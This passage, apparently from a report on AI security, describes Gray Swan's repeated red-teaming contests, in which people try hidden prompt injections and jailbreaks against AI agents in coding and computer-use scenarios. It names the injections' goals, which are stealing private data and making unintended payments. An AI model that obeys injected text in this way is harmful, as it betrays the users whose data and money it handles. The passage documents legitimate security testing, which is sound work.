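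Repeated contests can keep such a collection up to date. Gray Swan has held its contest on hidden injections at least six times since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The scenarios include coding and computer use, and the goals include stealing private data and making unintended payments. A larger round, with $300,000 in prizes, began in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the public contests use only models with safeguards on. The company also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards.

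Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, skilled attackers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. He says models have become much more robust since then. The top performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If contestants find fewer failures in future, developers will have to work out how much of the decline comes from better models and how much from a shortage of people who can break them.
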